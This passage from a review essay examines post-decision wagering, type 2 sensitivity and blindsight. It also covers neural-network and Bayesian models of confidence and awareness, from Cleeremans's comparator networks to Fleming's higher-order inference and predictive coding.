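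In the grammar experiment, type 2 d′ rose from 0.30 to 1.20 for people and from 0.53 to 1.05 for networks. This shared rise is better evidence for the simulation than the shares of advantageous wagers, which rose by only nine percentage points for the networks.

The last figure for the networks isn't reliable, though, because after long training they made mistakes on only 2% of trials, and their false-alarm rate depends on how they bet on those few. The table shows high bets on mistakes as 0.5% of all trials. If Pasquali and colleagues rounded to the nearest half a percentage point, as their figures suggest, the true value could be from 0.25% to 0.75%. With total errors held at 2%, type 2 d′ could then range from about 0.7 to 1.5.

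The well-trained networks also look much worse when compared with the ideal judge. At 98% accuracy, an ideal judge that bet high on as many right answers as the networks did would bet high on only about 0.4% of the wrong ones, because very few mistakes should look like confident right answers. The networks bet high on 25%. For the networks with short training, the ideal figure is 23% and the actual figure is 30%. Longer training therefore seems to have improved the answers much more than the judgement of them, although type 2 d′ alone suggests that the networks came to judge their answers nearly as well as people who knew the rules.

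The benchmark also has problems. Participants who knew the rules bet high on 27% of their wrong answers, whereas the ideal judge would have bet high on 46%. The participants may have reconsidered the strings after answering, or the benchmark's assumptions may not suit the task. Pasquali and colleagues also extrapolated these participants' figures from a graph.

### Which baseline counts as chance

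"Chance level" is the 50% expected from tossing a coin for each bet. The noisy networks bet high on only 31% of trials, so a coin toss isn't the right comparison. The next table shows what each group would have scored if it had placed the same number of high bets at random, and if it had always bet high.

| Condition | Advantageous wagers (%) | Same number of high bets at random (%) | Always high (%) |
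|---|---|---|---|
| GY, faint stimuli | 32 | 35 | 74 |
| GY, clear stimuli | 80 | 69 | 90 |
| Networks, extra noise | 48.5 | 39 | 78.5 |
| Networks, no extra noise | 66 | 53 | 80 |
| People, rules unexplained | 49 | 45 | 80.5 |
| People, rules explained | 72.6 | 55 | 73.3 |
| Networks, short training | 56 | 48 | 72 |
| Networks, long training | 65 | 63 | 98 |

The constant bettor, who always bets high, wins in every row, even against GY when he could see the stimuli and against people who knew the rules. Losing to this baseline therefore doesn't show a lack of awareness. The constant bettor wins because a low bet helps only when the answer is wrong, and all the groups were usually right. Even the answers on which the noisy networks bet low were mostly correct, so the networks would have done better to bet high on those too.

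Random betting at the same rate is the fairer baseline for self-knowledge. GY scored slightly below it with faint stimuli, while the noisy networks beat it by more than nine points. The well-trained grammar networks beat it by less than two points, because they made so few mistakes that good judgement could add little.

All these calculations use percentages pooled over many trials and, for the networks, over 15 separately trained copies. As with pooled epochs in the digit simulation, pooling can create sensitivity that no single network has, if the more accurate networks also bet high more often. Pooling networks that differ only in caution can instead hide sensitivity. Repeating the calculation for each network separately would show whether either happened here.

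The results for people have a similar weakness. If GY's percentages for faint stimuli came from 100 trials, the standard error of his type 2 d′ would be about 0.3. His score of −0.25 would then be compatible with no sensitivity, so we shouldn't conclude that he systematically bet on the wrong answers. The score would still be far below the 0.95 that the ideal judge would have reached.

### How stakes change the bets

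People may also bet low because they hate losing. Suppose that a bettor minds losing a pound λ times as much as he enjoys winning one. Raising the stake is worthwhile for him only if his chance of being right, p, satisfies

p > λ / (1 + λ)

If λ is 1, he should bet high whenever he thinks he is more likely right than wrong. If λ is 2, he needs to be at least 67% sure, so he may know that he is probably right and still prefer the low bet.

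Stephen Fleming and Raymond Dolan tested this in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*. Thirteen people decided whether a briefly shown string of letters was a word, and then bet on their answer. The low bet was always 50p, but the high bet was £1, £2, £5 or £10, depending on the block of trials. As it grew, people bet high on fewer of their right answers, even though their accuracy on the words stayed the same. The model that best fitted their choices multiplied losses by 2.74 on average. In the simple formula above, that would mean betting high only when at least 73% sure. (The full model also lets each extra pound matter less than the one before, so this is approximate.)

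Most of the change was in the criterion, as signal detection theory predicts. But type 2 d′ also fell for the faintest words, from 0.91 with £1 bets to 0.50 with £10 bets. Fleming and Dolan don't know why, but they suggest that the prospect of a large win or loss may interfere with how people monitor themselves. So it is risky to treat even type 2 d′ as a pure measure of what someone knows about their answers.

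Dienes and Seth (2009), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, compared wagering with asking people how confident they were. In an artificial grammar task, 40 students bet one or two sweets on each answer, and another 30 said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. The two groups were about equally accurate, at 65% and 67%. Type 2 d′ was 0.33 for wagering and 0.46 for verbal confidence, a difference that wasn't significant, so betting showed no advantage. But the betting group chose the low bet 63% of the time, while the verbal group said "guess" only 46% of the time.

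Dienes and Seth also asked most of the students how much they would pay for lottery tickets, to measure their attitude to risk. Among those who wagered, the more risk-averse students had a lower type 2 d′ (correlation 0.52). Risk aversion and type 2 d′ were not reliably related among those who gave verbal reports. An experimenter who relied on wagers alone could therefore have mistaken risk-averse students for less aware ones.

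As a remedy, Dienes and Seth tried no-loss gambling with another 30 students. After classifying a string, each student picked one of two shuffled cards, one of which was the winning card. The student then chose whether the classification or the card would decide if they won a sweet. Choosing the card meant giving up their own answer for an even chance of winning. Students chose the card only 28% of the time, and risk aversion made no detectable difference. When they chose it, 58% of their classifications were still correct. This is better evidence of knowledge that people don't know they have, because caution about losses can't explain it.

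### Does a bad bet show a lack of awareness?

Loss aversion affects how willing people are to bet high. Colin Clifford and colleagues also questioned what the bets measure, arguing that GY's don't show that he lacked awareness. As Persaud recounts, they built a signal detection model that used the same sensory evidence for GY's decisions and his bets, and it could reproduce his results. In such a model, a strict standard for betting high is enough to produce many low bets on right answers.

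Persaud replies that wagering doesn't assume two sources of information. If GY used the same evidence for his answers and his bets, he used it well for the answers but not for the bets, and Persaud finds this hard to explain unless GY lacked awareness. Loss aversion could explain it quite easily, since it would make him want to be surer before betting high. But that caution doesn't explain the faint-stimulus figures in the table above, where GY bet high on his mistakes at least as often as on his right answers. An equally accurate person who was only being cautious should have avoided most of those high bets on mistakes.

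Michel, who defends the use of confidence in consciousness research, also interprets GY's results as a loss of sensitivity. He argues that caution can't explain them because GY was willing to bet on stimuli in his blind field. The recalculated figures support him on sensitivity but not on caution, since GY's high bets fell from 74% of trials to 18%. A 2011 follow-up by Persaud and colleagues is more convincing because they matched GY's accuracy in his blind and sighted fields, and he still bet worse in the blind one.

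Other critics question the conclusion that awareness was absent rather than reduced. *Absence of advantageous wagering does not mean that awareness is fully abolished* (2010) objects to the chi-square test that Persaud and his colleagues used, because it can't accommodate bets that are partly independent of accuracy. Someone might know a little about which of her answers are right and still place too few good bets for the test to detect that knowledge.

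Anil Seth makes a more basic criticism in *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness* (2008), where he rejects the claim that bets measure awareness directly. A bet expresses a judgement about an answer, and seeing something is different from judging that one has identified it correctly. Seth thinks that no behaviour can measure consciousness directly, so researchers need a theory to connect the two. Persaud and his colleagues replied in *Commentary to Note by Seth* (2008), maintaining in the subtitle that experiments show what wagering measures. Experiments can show what makes bets better or worse, but they can't by themselves establish that a person who bets badly had no conscious experience of the stimulus.

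Michel makes one such connection by assuming that unconscious perception can improve people's answers more than it improves their judgement of those answers. He cites an experiment by Vlassova and colleagues (2014) in which people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Just before, the experimenters had shown them other moving dots, masked so well that people couldn't tell whether those dots moved together. When the hidden dots moved in the same direction as the visible ones, people's answers became more accurate, but their confidence and meta-d′ stayed the same.

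Michel accepts that confidence is probably quite an inaccurate measure of consciousness, since random noise and systematic biases also lower people's sensitivity to their own mistakes. He recommends comparing conditions that differ as little as possible except in what people consciously see. In the blindsight simulation, the modellers changed the input noise, which can alter bets without any change in consciousness.

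Overgaard, Timmermans and colleagues (2010), a group that included Cleeremans, argued that direct introspective reports of the experience itself are more suitable than wagers or confidence ratings. In one comparison that Michel cites, people who chose the lowest point on a scale of visual experience were right 27.9% of the time, just above chance, while people who chose the lowest level of confidence were right 36.6% of the time. The difference seems to show that confidence ratings miss some experiences.

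Michel disagrees. Someone might see the colour of a shape clearly but have no idea which way it is tilted. If the task is to report the tilt, she can truthfully say that she saw something and that her answer was a guess. Her experience of the colour doesn't show that she consciously saw the tilt. The two methods may measure different things, and researchers have to decide which feature they are asking about before choosing a method.

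### What a matching network can show

GY could also say whether he had seen something, so researchers could compare his bets with his reports. They have no comparable second source of evidence for the digit or grammar networks. The modellers labelled one condition conscious and the other unconscious before the networks placed any bets, so the labels do not come from how well the networks bet. Pasquali and colleagues acknowledge that none of their networks is conscious, and they present the bets as a model of how people evaluate themselves.

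For that more modest purpose, a network should match hit rates and false-alarm rates separately, because bettors who differ widely in both can make the same share of advantageous wagers. The blindsight simulation fails this test at the most important point, because its bets stayed informative about accuracy when GY's didn't. Cutting the connection between the two networks, which Pasquali and colleagues rejected as too obvious, would have made the bets unrelated to accuracy and brought them closer to his type 2 d′. A stricter test would be to hold the network fixed and use it to predict a new result, such as how bets change when the stakes rise but the stimuli stay the same.

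A simulation that passed would show that its mechanism could produce human betting behavior. It would also weaken the case for using bets to measure awareness. Dienes and Seth cite the 2007 digit simulation as proof that a simple learning algorithm can come to bet advantageously without being conscious.

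## Other ways to compute confidence

People may not have a second network even when a simulation's bets match theirs, because a simpler mechanism could produce the same bets. The simplest alternative uses one quantity for both the answer and the confidence in it.

Suppose Ana has to say whether a faint line tilts left or right. According to signal detection theory, each look at the line gives her a single value x, which tends to be negative for left tilts and positive for right tilts. Her answer depends on the sign of x, and her bet depends on how far x is from zero:

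answer = "right" if x > 0, "left" if x < 0

bet = high if |x| > c, low otherwise

Suppose x averages 1 for lines that tilt right and −1 for lines that tilt left, with a standard deviation of 1, and c is 1. When a line tilts right, x is above 0 on 84% of trials, above 1 on 50% and below −1 on 2.3%. Ana therefore answers correctly 84% of the time, and she bets high on 59% of her right answers but only 14% of her wrong ones. Her type 2 performance is good, even though she has no representation of her own states beyond x. If c rises to 2, she is just as accurate but bets high on only 19% of her right answers.

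Timmermans and colleagues object that this theory describes people's judgements but doesn't explain how the brain produces them, and in particular where c comes from. The objection is reasonable, but a simple rule could set c, such as raising it after each lost high bet and lowering it after each low bet on a right answer. Ana would then have learned only one number about herself, far less than Cleeremans's theory requires.

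They also object that a person who is guessing thinks either answer could be right, not that their own answer is wrong. This is a problem for type 2 scores that count a low bet on a wrong answer as a correct rejection. Ana's rule avoids this problem because she bets low when x is near zero, which is when either answer could be right.

### One signal or two

Models of this kind differ in what the bet depends on. Let s be the stimulus and let each ε be a separate source of noise. In all three versions below, the answer depends on x = s + ε₁.

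- In a first-order model, confidence depends on x too.
- In a hierarchical model, it depends on a degraded copy of x, such as y = x + ε₂.
- In a dual-channel model, it depends on a separate signal from the stimulus, y = s + ε₂.

Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau compared the three kinds of model and found that hierarchical models fitted best. Timmermans and colleagues accept this result but still prefer a design with a second route. Their main evidence is an experiment on artificial grammars by Ryan Scott and colleagues. People classified strings no better than chance, yet they were more confident when they were right. If x contains no information about the stimulus, a copy of x can't contain any either, so a hierarchical model should fail here. A dual-channel model can succeed because y may contain information that x lacks.

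This argument assumes that the answers reveal all the information in x, which they may not. Suppose that grammatical and ungrammatical strings feel equally familiar on average, but that familiarity varies twice as much among the grammatical ones (a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1). Someone who says "grammatical" whenever x is above 0 will be right half the time, which is chance. If she is confident only when x is above 2, she will be confident about 15.9% of the grammatical strings and 2.3% of the ungrammatical ones, so 87% of her confident answers will be right. Her answers and her confidence both depend on x, but the threshold she uses for her answers doesn't help her tell the strings apart. Scott's participants may not have done this. If they did, all their confident answers would be "grammatical", which can be checked. Participants might also have kept thinking after they answered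 and realised that they had made a mistake.

Timmermans and colleagues suggest that their comparator could explain Scott's result because it holds the first-order network's error as a pattern, whereas the first-order network uses only the total. Two strings with the same total error might differ in where the errors fall. This is plausible, but they didn't simulate Scott's experiment. In their grammar simulation, type 2 performance followed type 1 performance. They acknowledge that this is what a purely hierarchical design would predict.

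*The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* describes related evidence from a study by Garric and colleagues of 17 patients with damage to the visual cortex on one side. Four of them couldn't identify a stimulus, but their ratings on a scale that included "I felt something" still distinguished trials with a stimulus from trials without one. Three of these four were also at chance when they had to say whether a stimulus was there. This condition, "blindsense", is roughly the reverse of blindsight. It would be hard to explain with a single signal and sensible criteria, but four patients are too few to support a firm conclusion.

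### A network with two outputs

The signals in these models are single numbers that the modeller made up. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* (Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues, 2023) instead trained a deep network on images. The network had one output layer for its answer and another for the probability that the answer was right. Both layers took their input from the same last hidden layer. The target for the confidence output was 1 after a right answer and 0 after a wrong one.

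Webb and colleagues' model is quite close to the 2007 digit simulation by Cleeremans and colleagues, where betting units also learned from right and wrong answers. But Webb and colleagues varied the contrast and noise of the images, tested the network on digits it hadn't seen in training, and compared conditions in which it was equally accurate. Tracking the overall success rate therefore can't explain their results. Their confidence output is also less separate from the network that answers than a second-order network would be, because errors in confidence helped train the hidden layers that produce the answer.

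The positive evidence bias appears when people see a dim digit with little noise and a bright digit with a lot of noise. They may name both equally well but feel surer about the bright one. Many researchers took this to mean that people judge their confidence mainly by the evidence for their answer and neglect the evidence against it, which seemed irrational. Some models build the bias in. *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making* gives the example of a model by Maniscalco and colleagues in which one type of neuron drives decisions and another drives confidence.

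Webb and colleagues didn't build it in, but it appeared anyway. It also appeared with photographs of objects, and in a network that learned from rewards and could decline to answer in return for a small, certain reward. They then changed the training images:

| What varied in training | Effect on confidence at equal accuracy |
|---|---|
| Contrast and noise | Higher for bright, noisy images, by 0.05 |
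| Contrast only | Higher for bright, noisy images, by 0.27 |
| Noise only | Higher for dim, clean images |
| Both, in a fixed ratio | No difference |

When contrast varies, bright images are usually easier, so a network should be more confident about them if its confidence is to match its accuracy. The test is unusual because the experimenters add just enough noise to cancel this advantage, so a network that relies on brightness may be overconfident. Similarly, someone who has always understood loud voices better than quiet ones may be too sure of what she heard from a loud voice on a crackling phone line.

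The network didn't need separate evidence for confidence either. When it chose between two digits, two dimensions accounted for more than 97% of the variation in its last hidden layer. One predicted its answer, and the other, which was roughly the absolute value of the first, predicted its confidence, much like x and |x| in Ana's case. The absolute value of the answer output also showed the same biases. So the biases aren't evidence that people have a separate observer, although the confidence training may have helped to shape the shared layers.

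Kozyra, O’Neill and Fleming (2026), in *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces*, offer another explanation that doesn't require training. Suppose that Ana has to choose between two digits but can't help considering all ten. With evidence xᵢ for each digit i and a sensitivity of 1, her confidence in her choice a is

confidence = e^(xₐ) / Σᵢ e^(xᵢ)

If she considers only two digits, with evidence of 2 and 1, her confidence is 0.73. If the evidence for both rises by 1, her confidence stays at 0.73, because only the difference matters. With eight more digits at 0, the same rise takes her confidence from 0.41 to 0.57. Her choice between the two digits is no more accurate, but she is surer of it because both now stand out more from the other eight.

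Kozyra and colleagues retrained Webb's network on between two and ten digits and found that the bias grew with the number of digits. But their formula predicts no bias with two alternatives, and Webb's network showed a bias when choosing between only two tilts, so training must matter too. On the other hand, they cite a study by Sepulveda and colleagues in which the bias reversed when people had to pick the less valuable of two items. People could make this change at once, whereas Webb's network would presumably need retraining.

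The bias may not be the best evidence about confidence. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* points out that models with a positive evidence rule usually do worse than models in which confidence is noisy or depends on visibility.

Webb and colleagues also simulated blindsight by reducing activity in the trained network's first layer to 1% of its normal level. The network still classified images well, but its confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A more cautious confidence criterion can't explain this, because Webb and colleagues set the criteria separately for the damaged network. The simulation is closer to GY's bets in this respect than the comparator networks were, because their confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones despite the noise.

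The network was worse at reproducing the finding that damaging or inactivating some brain regions impairs confidence but not decisions. A simulated lesion to its last hidden layer did not impair confidence alone, because the units for answers and confidence were mixed there. A separate second-order network would easily reproduce this finding.

### Awareness as an inferred state

The models so far mostly concern confidence in an answer, which is different from awareness of a stimulus. In *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space*, Fleming (2019) tries to explain how people decide whether to say they saw something.

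He assumes that the brain has a generative model, meaning a model of how its sensory data come about. It has three levels:

1. An awareness state A is either "present" or "absent".
2. If A is "present", the perceptual state W is one of many contents, such as a left tilt or a right tilt. If A is "absent", W has only one possible value, no content.
3. W determines the average of the sensory data X, and noise does the rest.

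Perception runs this model backwards. To answer "Did you see anything?", the brain calculates

P(A | X) ∝ P(A) Σ_W P(W | A) P(X | W)

The sum covers all possible contents, so the brain doesn't have to decide what it saw before deciding whether it saw anything.

In one of Fleming's simulations, X has two features. Their averages are 1.5 and 0.5 for a left tilt, 0.5 and 1.5 for a right tilt, and 0.5 and 0.5 for no stimulus, all with a standard deviation of 1. The table applies the formula to three samples, assuming that a stimulus is present half the time and that both tilts are equally common.

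| Sample X | Probability that something is present | Probability of a left tilt, if something is |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| (2, 2) | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.38 | 0.82 |

With the second sample, the observer would report seeing something but have no idea which way it tilted. With the third, she would say she saw nothing, but if the experimenter made her guess, she would say "left" and probably be right. This resembles blindsight but doesn't require any damage.

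Fleming contrasts his model with a flat one by Jean-Rémi King and Stanislas Dehaene, in which "absent" is one more category beside "left" and "right". If the flat model gives "absent" a prior probability of one half and each tilt a quarter, its probabilities for the two tilts add up to exactly the numbers in the middle column. So we can't tell from people's reports alone whether the brain has a separate state for presence.

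Fleming therefore looks for evidence in the brain. He measures how much each sample changes the model's probabilities, which he takes as a rough guide to neural activity. At the level of contents, "seen" decisions involve larger changes than "unseen" ones. He suggests that this explains why activity often spreads widely through the brain when people report seeing a stimulus. But a flat model with the same prior probabilities gives the same asymmetry, because it assigns the same probabilities to the contents.

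Fleming's prediction for the awareness state is more distinctive: "seen" and "unseen" decisions should involve changes of about the same size. Global workspace theory, as Fleming reads it, predicts little prefrontal activity when no stimulus gets through. Katharina Merten and Andreas Nieder trained monkeys to report whether a faint shape was present, and found separate groups of prefrontal neurons for "present" and "absent", with responses of similar strength. This result favours Fleming's prediction, but the monkeys had to report absence to earn their reward, so the neurons may have represented the decision rather than awareness.

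Fleming considers his model compatible with Cleeremans's theory, because a brain would have to learn many particular contents before it could form a general state of presence. But he specified that state himself, and how brains learn it is one of the open questions he lists.

### Telling perception from imagination

Fleming's awareness state has only one dimension, which makes imagination hard to explain. If you picture an apple vividly, your brain may represent it strongly, yet you don't think you see one. *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty* (Peters and Azimi Asrari, 2025) describes perceptual reality monitoring, a theory with a second dimension. Hakwan Lau, who also worked on the deep network with two outputs, proposed that a mechanism in the brain estimates both how strong a representation is and whether it comes from the world or from the brain itself. If the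 mechanism misclassifies noise as coming from the world, the person hallucinates.

Samuel Gershman compared this mechanism to part of a generative adversarial network. Such a system consists of two networks with opposite goals. A generator produces fake images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. In Gershman's comparison, the prefrontal cortex is the discriminator and the images are patterns of activity in the brain. If perception and imagination are equally common, the best possible discriminator would give a pattern r the score

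D(r) = P(r | perception) / [P(r | perception) + P(r | imagery or noise)]

A pattern that occurs in 3% of perceptions and 1% of imaginings would get a score of 0.75, so the person would probably take it as real.

A discriminator is the most direct rival to Cleeremans's idea of a network that detects hallucinations. Both are learned observers of first-order states, but Cleeremans's network compares a state with its input, while a discriminator could use the state alone.

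Kawato and Cortese (2021), in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, object that a discriminator needs labelled examples. A computer program can label each image by whether it came from the generator, but the brain has no outside source of labels for which of its patterns are real. Assuming such labels amounts to assuming a little person inside who already knows the answer. A defender could reply that the brain often has some evidence, because it starts some of its imaginings deliberately, and that it could train on those cases to judge harder ones. But this wouldn't provide labels for spontaneous noise, which matters most for hallucinations.

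The comparison also can't be complete. The generator is trained to fool the discriminator, and in theory training ends when the discriminator can only guess which inputs are fake. A brain that trained its imagination this way would end up unable to tell seeing from imagining.

### Modules that check themselves

Kawato and Cortese's own proposal, the cognitive reality monitoring network, is meant to avoid the need for labels. It divides the brain into many modules, each with a pair of models. In vision, one estimates what is in the world from the incoming signal, giving a representation x, while the other works from more abstract representations and predicts what x should be, giving x̂. The two should agree if the module suits the situation. Each module's error combines their disagreement with the reward prediction error δ, the difference between expected and actual reward:

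e² = ‖x − x̂‖² + wδ²

Here w sets how much rewards count. A network in the prefrontal cortex then converts the errors into responsibility signals, which are larger for modules with smaller errors:

λᵢ = exp(−eᵢ²/σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−eⱼ²/σ²)

The constant σ determines how strongly the differences count. At high levels of the hierarchy, the network also multiplies each responsibility signal by a learned expectation of how suitable the module will be. It learns these expectations from the responsibility signals, so it doesn't need outside labels for what is real.

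Kawato and Cortese identify metacognition with the responsibility signals of particular modules, and propose that consciousness depends on the entropy of all of them:

S = −Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ

Entropy is low when one module dominates, and the person is then conscious of what that module represents. If three modules, for vision, hearing and touch, have e²/σ² values of 0.5, 3 and 3, their responsibility signals are 0.86, 0.07 and 0.07, and the entropy S is about 0.5. If all three values are 3, each signal is one third and S is about 1.1, the maximum for three modules. Kawato and Cortese interpret high entropy as a sign that no module suits the situation.

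But if all three values are 0.5, S is also 1.1, because the formula for λ depends only on the differences between the errors. A person who sees, hears and feels something perfectly would have the same entropy as a person whose senses all fail, and by this rule neither would be conscious. The learned expectations might distinguish these two cases at the higher levels, but the rule needs a measure of the errors' overall size.

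Cortese and Kawato (2024), in *The cognitive reality monitoring network and theories of consciousness*, accept that consciousness is unitary in their model and cite binocular rivalry in support. When each eye sees a different picture, people usually experience the two in turn rather than as a mixture. This rivalry shows that two interpretations of the same place compete, but it doesn't show that sight competes with hearing in the same way, and people watching a film seem to experience the picture and the sound together.

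The model's empirical support comes mainly from an experiment by Cortese and colleagues (2020). A computer sorted participants' brain activity into two states, each with a different best action, without telling participants what the states were. Participants still learned to choose the better action within a few hundred trials. Those who were better at judging their own perceptual decisions also learned better, and greater confidence went with smaller reward prediction errors. Kawato and Cortese had these findings when they designed the model, so it still needs to predict something new.

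It makes the unusual prediction that people can judge their confidence in several things at once, such as the colour and motion of the same dots, as quickly and as well as they judge one. This follows from each module having its own responsibility signal.

### Learning how uncertain to be

None of these accounts says much about how a brain knows what level of uncertainty is normal. Peters and Azimi Asrari separate three kinds of higher-order representation that could work together. A likelihood-like one estimates how unreliable a first-order representation is now. A prior-like one holds the brain's expectations, from experience, about how unreliable such representations usually are. A posterior-like one combines them, and reports of confidence depend on the result. In their notation, roughly,

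P(uncertainty | estimate) ∝ P(estimate | uncertainty) P(uncertainty)

For example, suppose that a driver's view is unreliable on 20% of mornings. Her brain's momentary estimate is "unreliable" on 70% of those mornings and, by mistake, on 30% of the others. When the estimate is "unreliable", the probability that her view is unreliable is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or 37%, so she may drive on quite confidently. If she moves to a foggy valley where her view is unreliable on 60% of mornings, the same estimate implies a 78% probability. Until she learns the new frequency, she will be too confident, even though her momentary estimate is as accurate as before.

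Peters and Winter applied this idea to peripheral vision. They found that simple errors in people's expectations about uncertainty at the edge of the visual field could explain why their confidence there doesn't match their accuracy.

Of the rival accounts, this one is closest to Cleeremans's claim that brains learn about their own representations. The prior is about the brain's own signals and can come only from experience or inheritance. But learning a prior doesn't require a second network that re-represents everything in the first. Webb's network behaves as if bright images were reliable, and this expectation may exist only in its connection weights. Peters and Azimi Asrari want to find active representations of such expectations in the brain. Finding them would be stronger evidence for Cleeremans's claim. They point out that most studies look only for activity that matches the final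 report, and so can't separate the momentary estimate from the expectation.

### Results that could separate the models

Ordinary confidence ratings won't distinguish between these models, since a single signal with a suitable criterion can fit most of the ratings. Experimenters need cases where the models predict different results.

Two explanations of the positive evidence bias make different predictions about what happens when people's expectations change. If the bias comes from the images people have learned from, as Webb and colleagues propose, it should shrink or reverse only after practice with different images. If it comes from the number of alternatives people consider, telling them to expect more kinds of stimulus should strengthen it immediately, even if the stimuli stay the same. Both explanations could be true, and the speed of the change would help show how much each contributes.

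Experiments like Scott's could separate hierarchical models from dual-channel ones if the experimenters analyzed "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" answers separately and limited the time participants had to reconsider. A badly placed criterion would make confidence informative for one answer and misleading or rare for the other. If confidence distinguished right from wrong within both, a second source of information would be more likely. Damage that impairs only confidence is less useful for telling the models apart, because it could disable either a separate channel or a mechanism that monitors the first channel.

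To compare Fleming's model with perceptual reality monitoring, experimenters could ask people to imagine a faint pattern, sometimes show them the pattern as they imagine it, and use brain activity to match the imagined and perceived patterns in strength. A one-dimensional awareness state should then be the same for both. A reality monitor could still distinguish them, and brain activity that predicted the monitor's mistakes would be especially good evidence for perceptual reality monitoring.

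The most relevant question for Cleeremans's theory is what people learn from feedback on their confidence. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Maniscalco and colleagues in which such feedback largely removed one of the mismatches between accuracy and confidence. People can therefore learn to judge themselves better, but perhaps only on that task. A stronger test would give feedback on confidence in one task, such as judging tilts, and then measure type 2 sensitivity in another, such as recognising words, with accuracy held constant. If people only became more or less willing to bet high, a new criterion would explain the change. If they got better at detecting their mistakes in the word task, they would have learned something about their own states that wasn't specific to the first task.

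## Networks that predict their own activity

People can learn from feedback on their confidence only if someone marks their answers, but a brain that predicted its own activity could correct each prediction using the activity that followed. Cleeremans, in *Prediction as a Computational Correlate of Consciousness* (2014), thinks that brains learn about themselves in this way. On his account, a brain learns to predict one region's activity from another's in an inner loop, and the models it learns there serve as its metarepresentations.

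### From one motor area to another

His example is the link between the supplementary motor area (SMA), which helps prepare movements, and the primary motor cortex (M1). With his later suggestion about intention added, the argument has four steps:

1. Activity in the SMA regularly precedes activity in M1.
2. The brain doesn't know this, because the regularity exists only in its connections.
3. By learning to predict its own activity, the brain comes to represent the link as an active pattern that other regions can use.
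4. The person feels this representation as an intention to move.

The first step has good support, but mostly in one direction, from movement back to earlier SMA activity. *Tracking Plasticity*, a brain-imaging study of expert dancers, cites research showing that the SMA becomes active before a sequence of movements begins, and also when people only imagine moving. Suppose the SMA was active before all 100 of a dancer's movements, and also on 300 occasions when she only imagined one. SMA activity would precede every movement, but a brain has to predict forwards, from SMA activity to movement, and that prediction would be right only 25% of the time.

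A regular sequence of activity in the supplementary motor area (SMA) and then the primary motor cortex (M1) doesn't show that the SMA drives M1. *Free will and neurosurgical resections of the supplementary motor area* cites brain-imaging studies in which other regions, including parts of the parietal cortex, became active several seconds before the SMA. One of these regions might drive both motor areas. Cleeremans calls the link between the SMA and M1 causal, but a falling barometer predicts rain without causing it, and a brain that only learned to predict M1 couldn't tell whether the SMA's activity caused M1's or merely preceded it.

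The second step is an assumption of the theory, and the third is less simple than it looks. Let a be the activity of the SMA and b the activity of M1 a moment later. A simple learner could predict b and correct itself like this:

b̂ = wa

Δw = η(b − b̂)a

If a is always 1, b is always 0.8 and η is 0.5, the weight w goes from 0 to 0.4, then 0.6, then 0.7. Brains can very probably learn something like this. But the resulting active pattern, b̂, is about M1, not the link. The knowledge of the link is in w, which is another connection, so by Cleeremans's own standard the brain still doesn't know about it. To represent the link, a unit's activity would have to depend on whether the SMA is currently driving M1. It might be high when the dancer is about to jump and low when she only imagines jumping. In 2020, Cleeremans and colleagues had their neuron C represent such a relationship, but they gave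 no learning rule that would produce that representation.

The step to intention is the most speculative. In 2014 Cleeremans used the motor areas only to illustrate knowledge that stays locked in synapses, and he didn't mention intention. The best evidence that the SMA is involved in the feeling of intending comes from electrical stimulation. According to the review of SMA surgery, weak stimulation of the area can give patients an "urge to move", and stronger stimulation can produce movements that they often experience as more or less voluntary. But the urge could come directly from SMA activity, without any learned representation of what usually follows. Stimulating the parietal cortex can also produce urges to move. Cleeremans would need evidence that the urge depends on learning, for example that it grows as someone learns a new way of controlling a movement.

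### Checking what an action does

There is much better evidence that brains predict the effects of their commands on the body. When a motor region sends a command u, other regions receive a duplicate of it, called an efference copy. A forward model uses the copy to predict what the senses will register:

ŝ = F(u)

Kawato and Cortese explain that forward models are easy to train because the actual feedback soon arrives and serves as the teaching signal. An inverse model, which computes the command needed to produce a desired movement, is harder to train because nothing in the brain supplies the ideal command. Kawato's group proposed that the brain uses the corrections from its feedback controllers as a rough substitute.

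The comparator account of agency builds on forward models. As *Awareness as observational heterarchy* summarises it, the brain compares the predicted feedback with the actual feedback, and when they agree, the person feels that the movement is her own. If you move a computer mouse to the right and the cursor follows, the mismatch ‖s − ŝ‖ is small, and you feel that you are moving the cursor. If a technician has taken control of your computer and the cursor goes left, the mismatch is large and the feeling disappears.

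According to Nahab (2011), this checking usually happens outside awareness, and people notice it only when the sense of agency fails. Several regions then become more active, including the cerebellum, parts of the parietal cortex and the SMA. The SMA is therefore involved in both the urge to move and the loss of agency, so its activity is harder to treat as a sign of one particular feeling.

A small mismatch between prediction and outcome can't fully explain the sense of agency. Someone resting her hand on a table correctly predicts that it will stay there, but she doesn't usually feel that she is keeping it there. People also sometimes attribute an action to their own intention when somebody else carried it out. *Computational cognitive modelling of action awareness* describes a broader hypothesis by Patrick Haggard and colleagues, in which awareness of an action combines prediction beforehand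 with trying to make sense of the action afterwards.

Forward models also explain little about how a brain could know its own representations, since a brain could have excellent forward models and no metarepresentations. They take one of the brain's own states as input, but they predict things like the position of a hand or the feel of a cup. Esser and colleagues therefore treat loops of this kind as first-order learning.

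### Predictive coding inside the brain

To extend prediction from the body to the brain itself, Cleeremans draws on predictive coding. In this theory, each level of a hierarchy predicts the activity of the level below, and only the error travels upwards:

e = h₁ − G(h₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the activities of the lower and higher levels, and G is the learned prediction. If the higher level represents a dog, it might predict edges for two ears and four legs, so a third ear would produce an error.

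A predictive coding hierarchy already predicts one region's activity from another's, but it can do this without metarepresentation. In a two-level network trained on photographs, the higher level can predict the lower level's activity by representing the dog in a photograph, without representing the lower level as something that carries information. Cleeremans's theory requires a region that learns about another region's representations, for example that they become unreliable in dim light. Predictive coding allows for such regions but doesn't require them.

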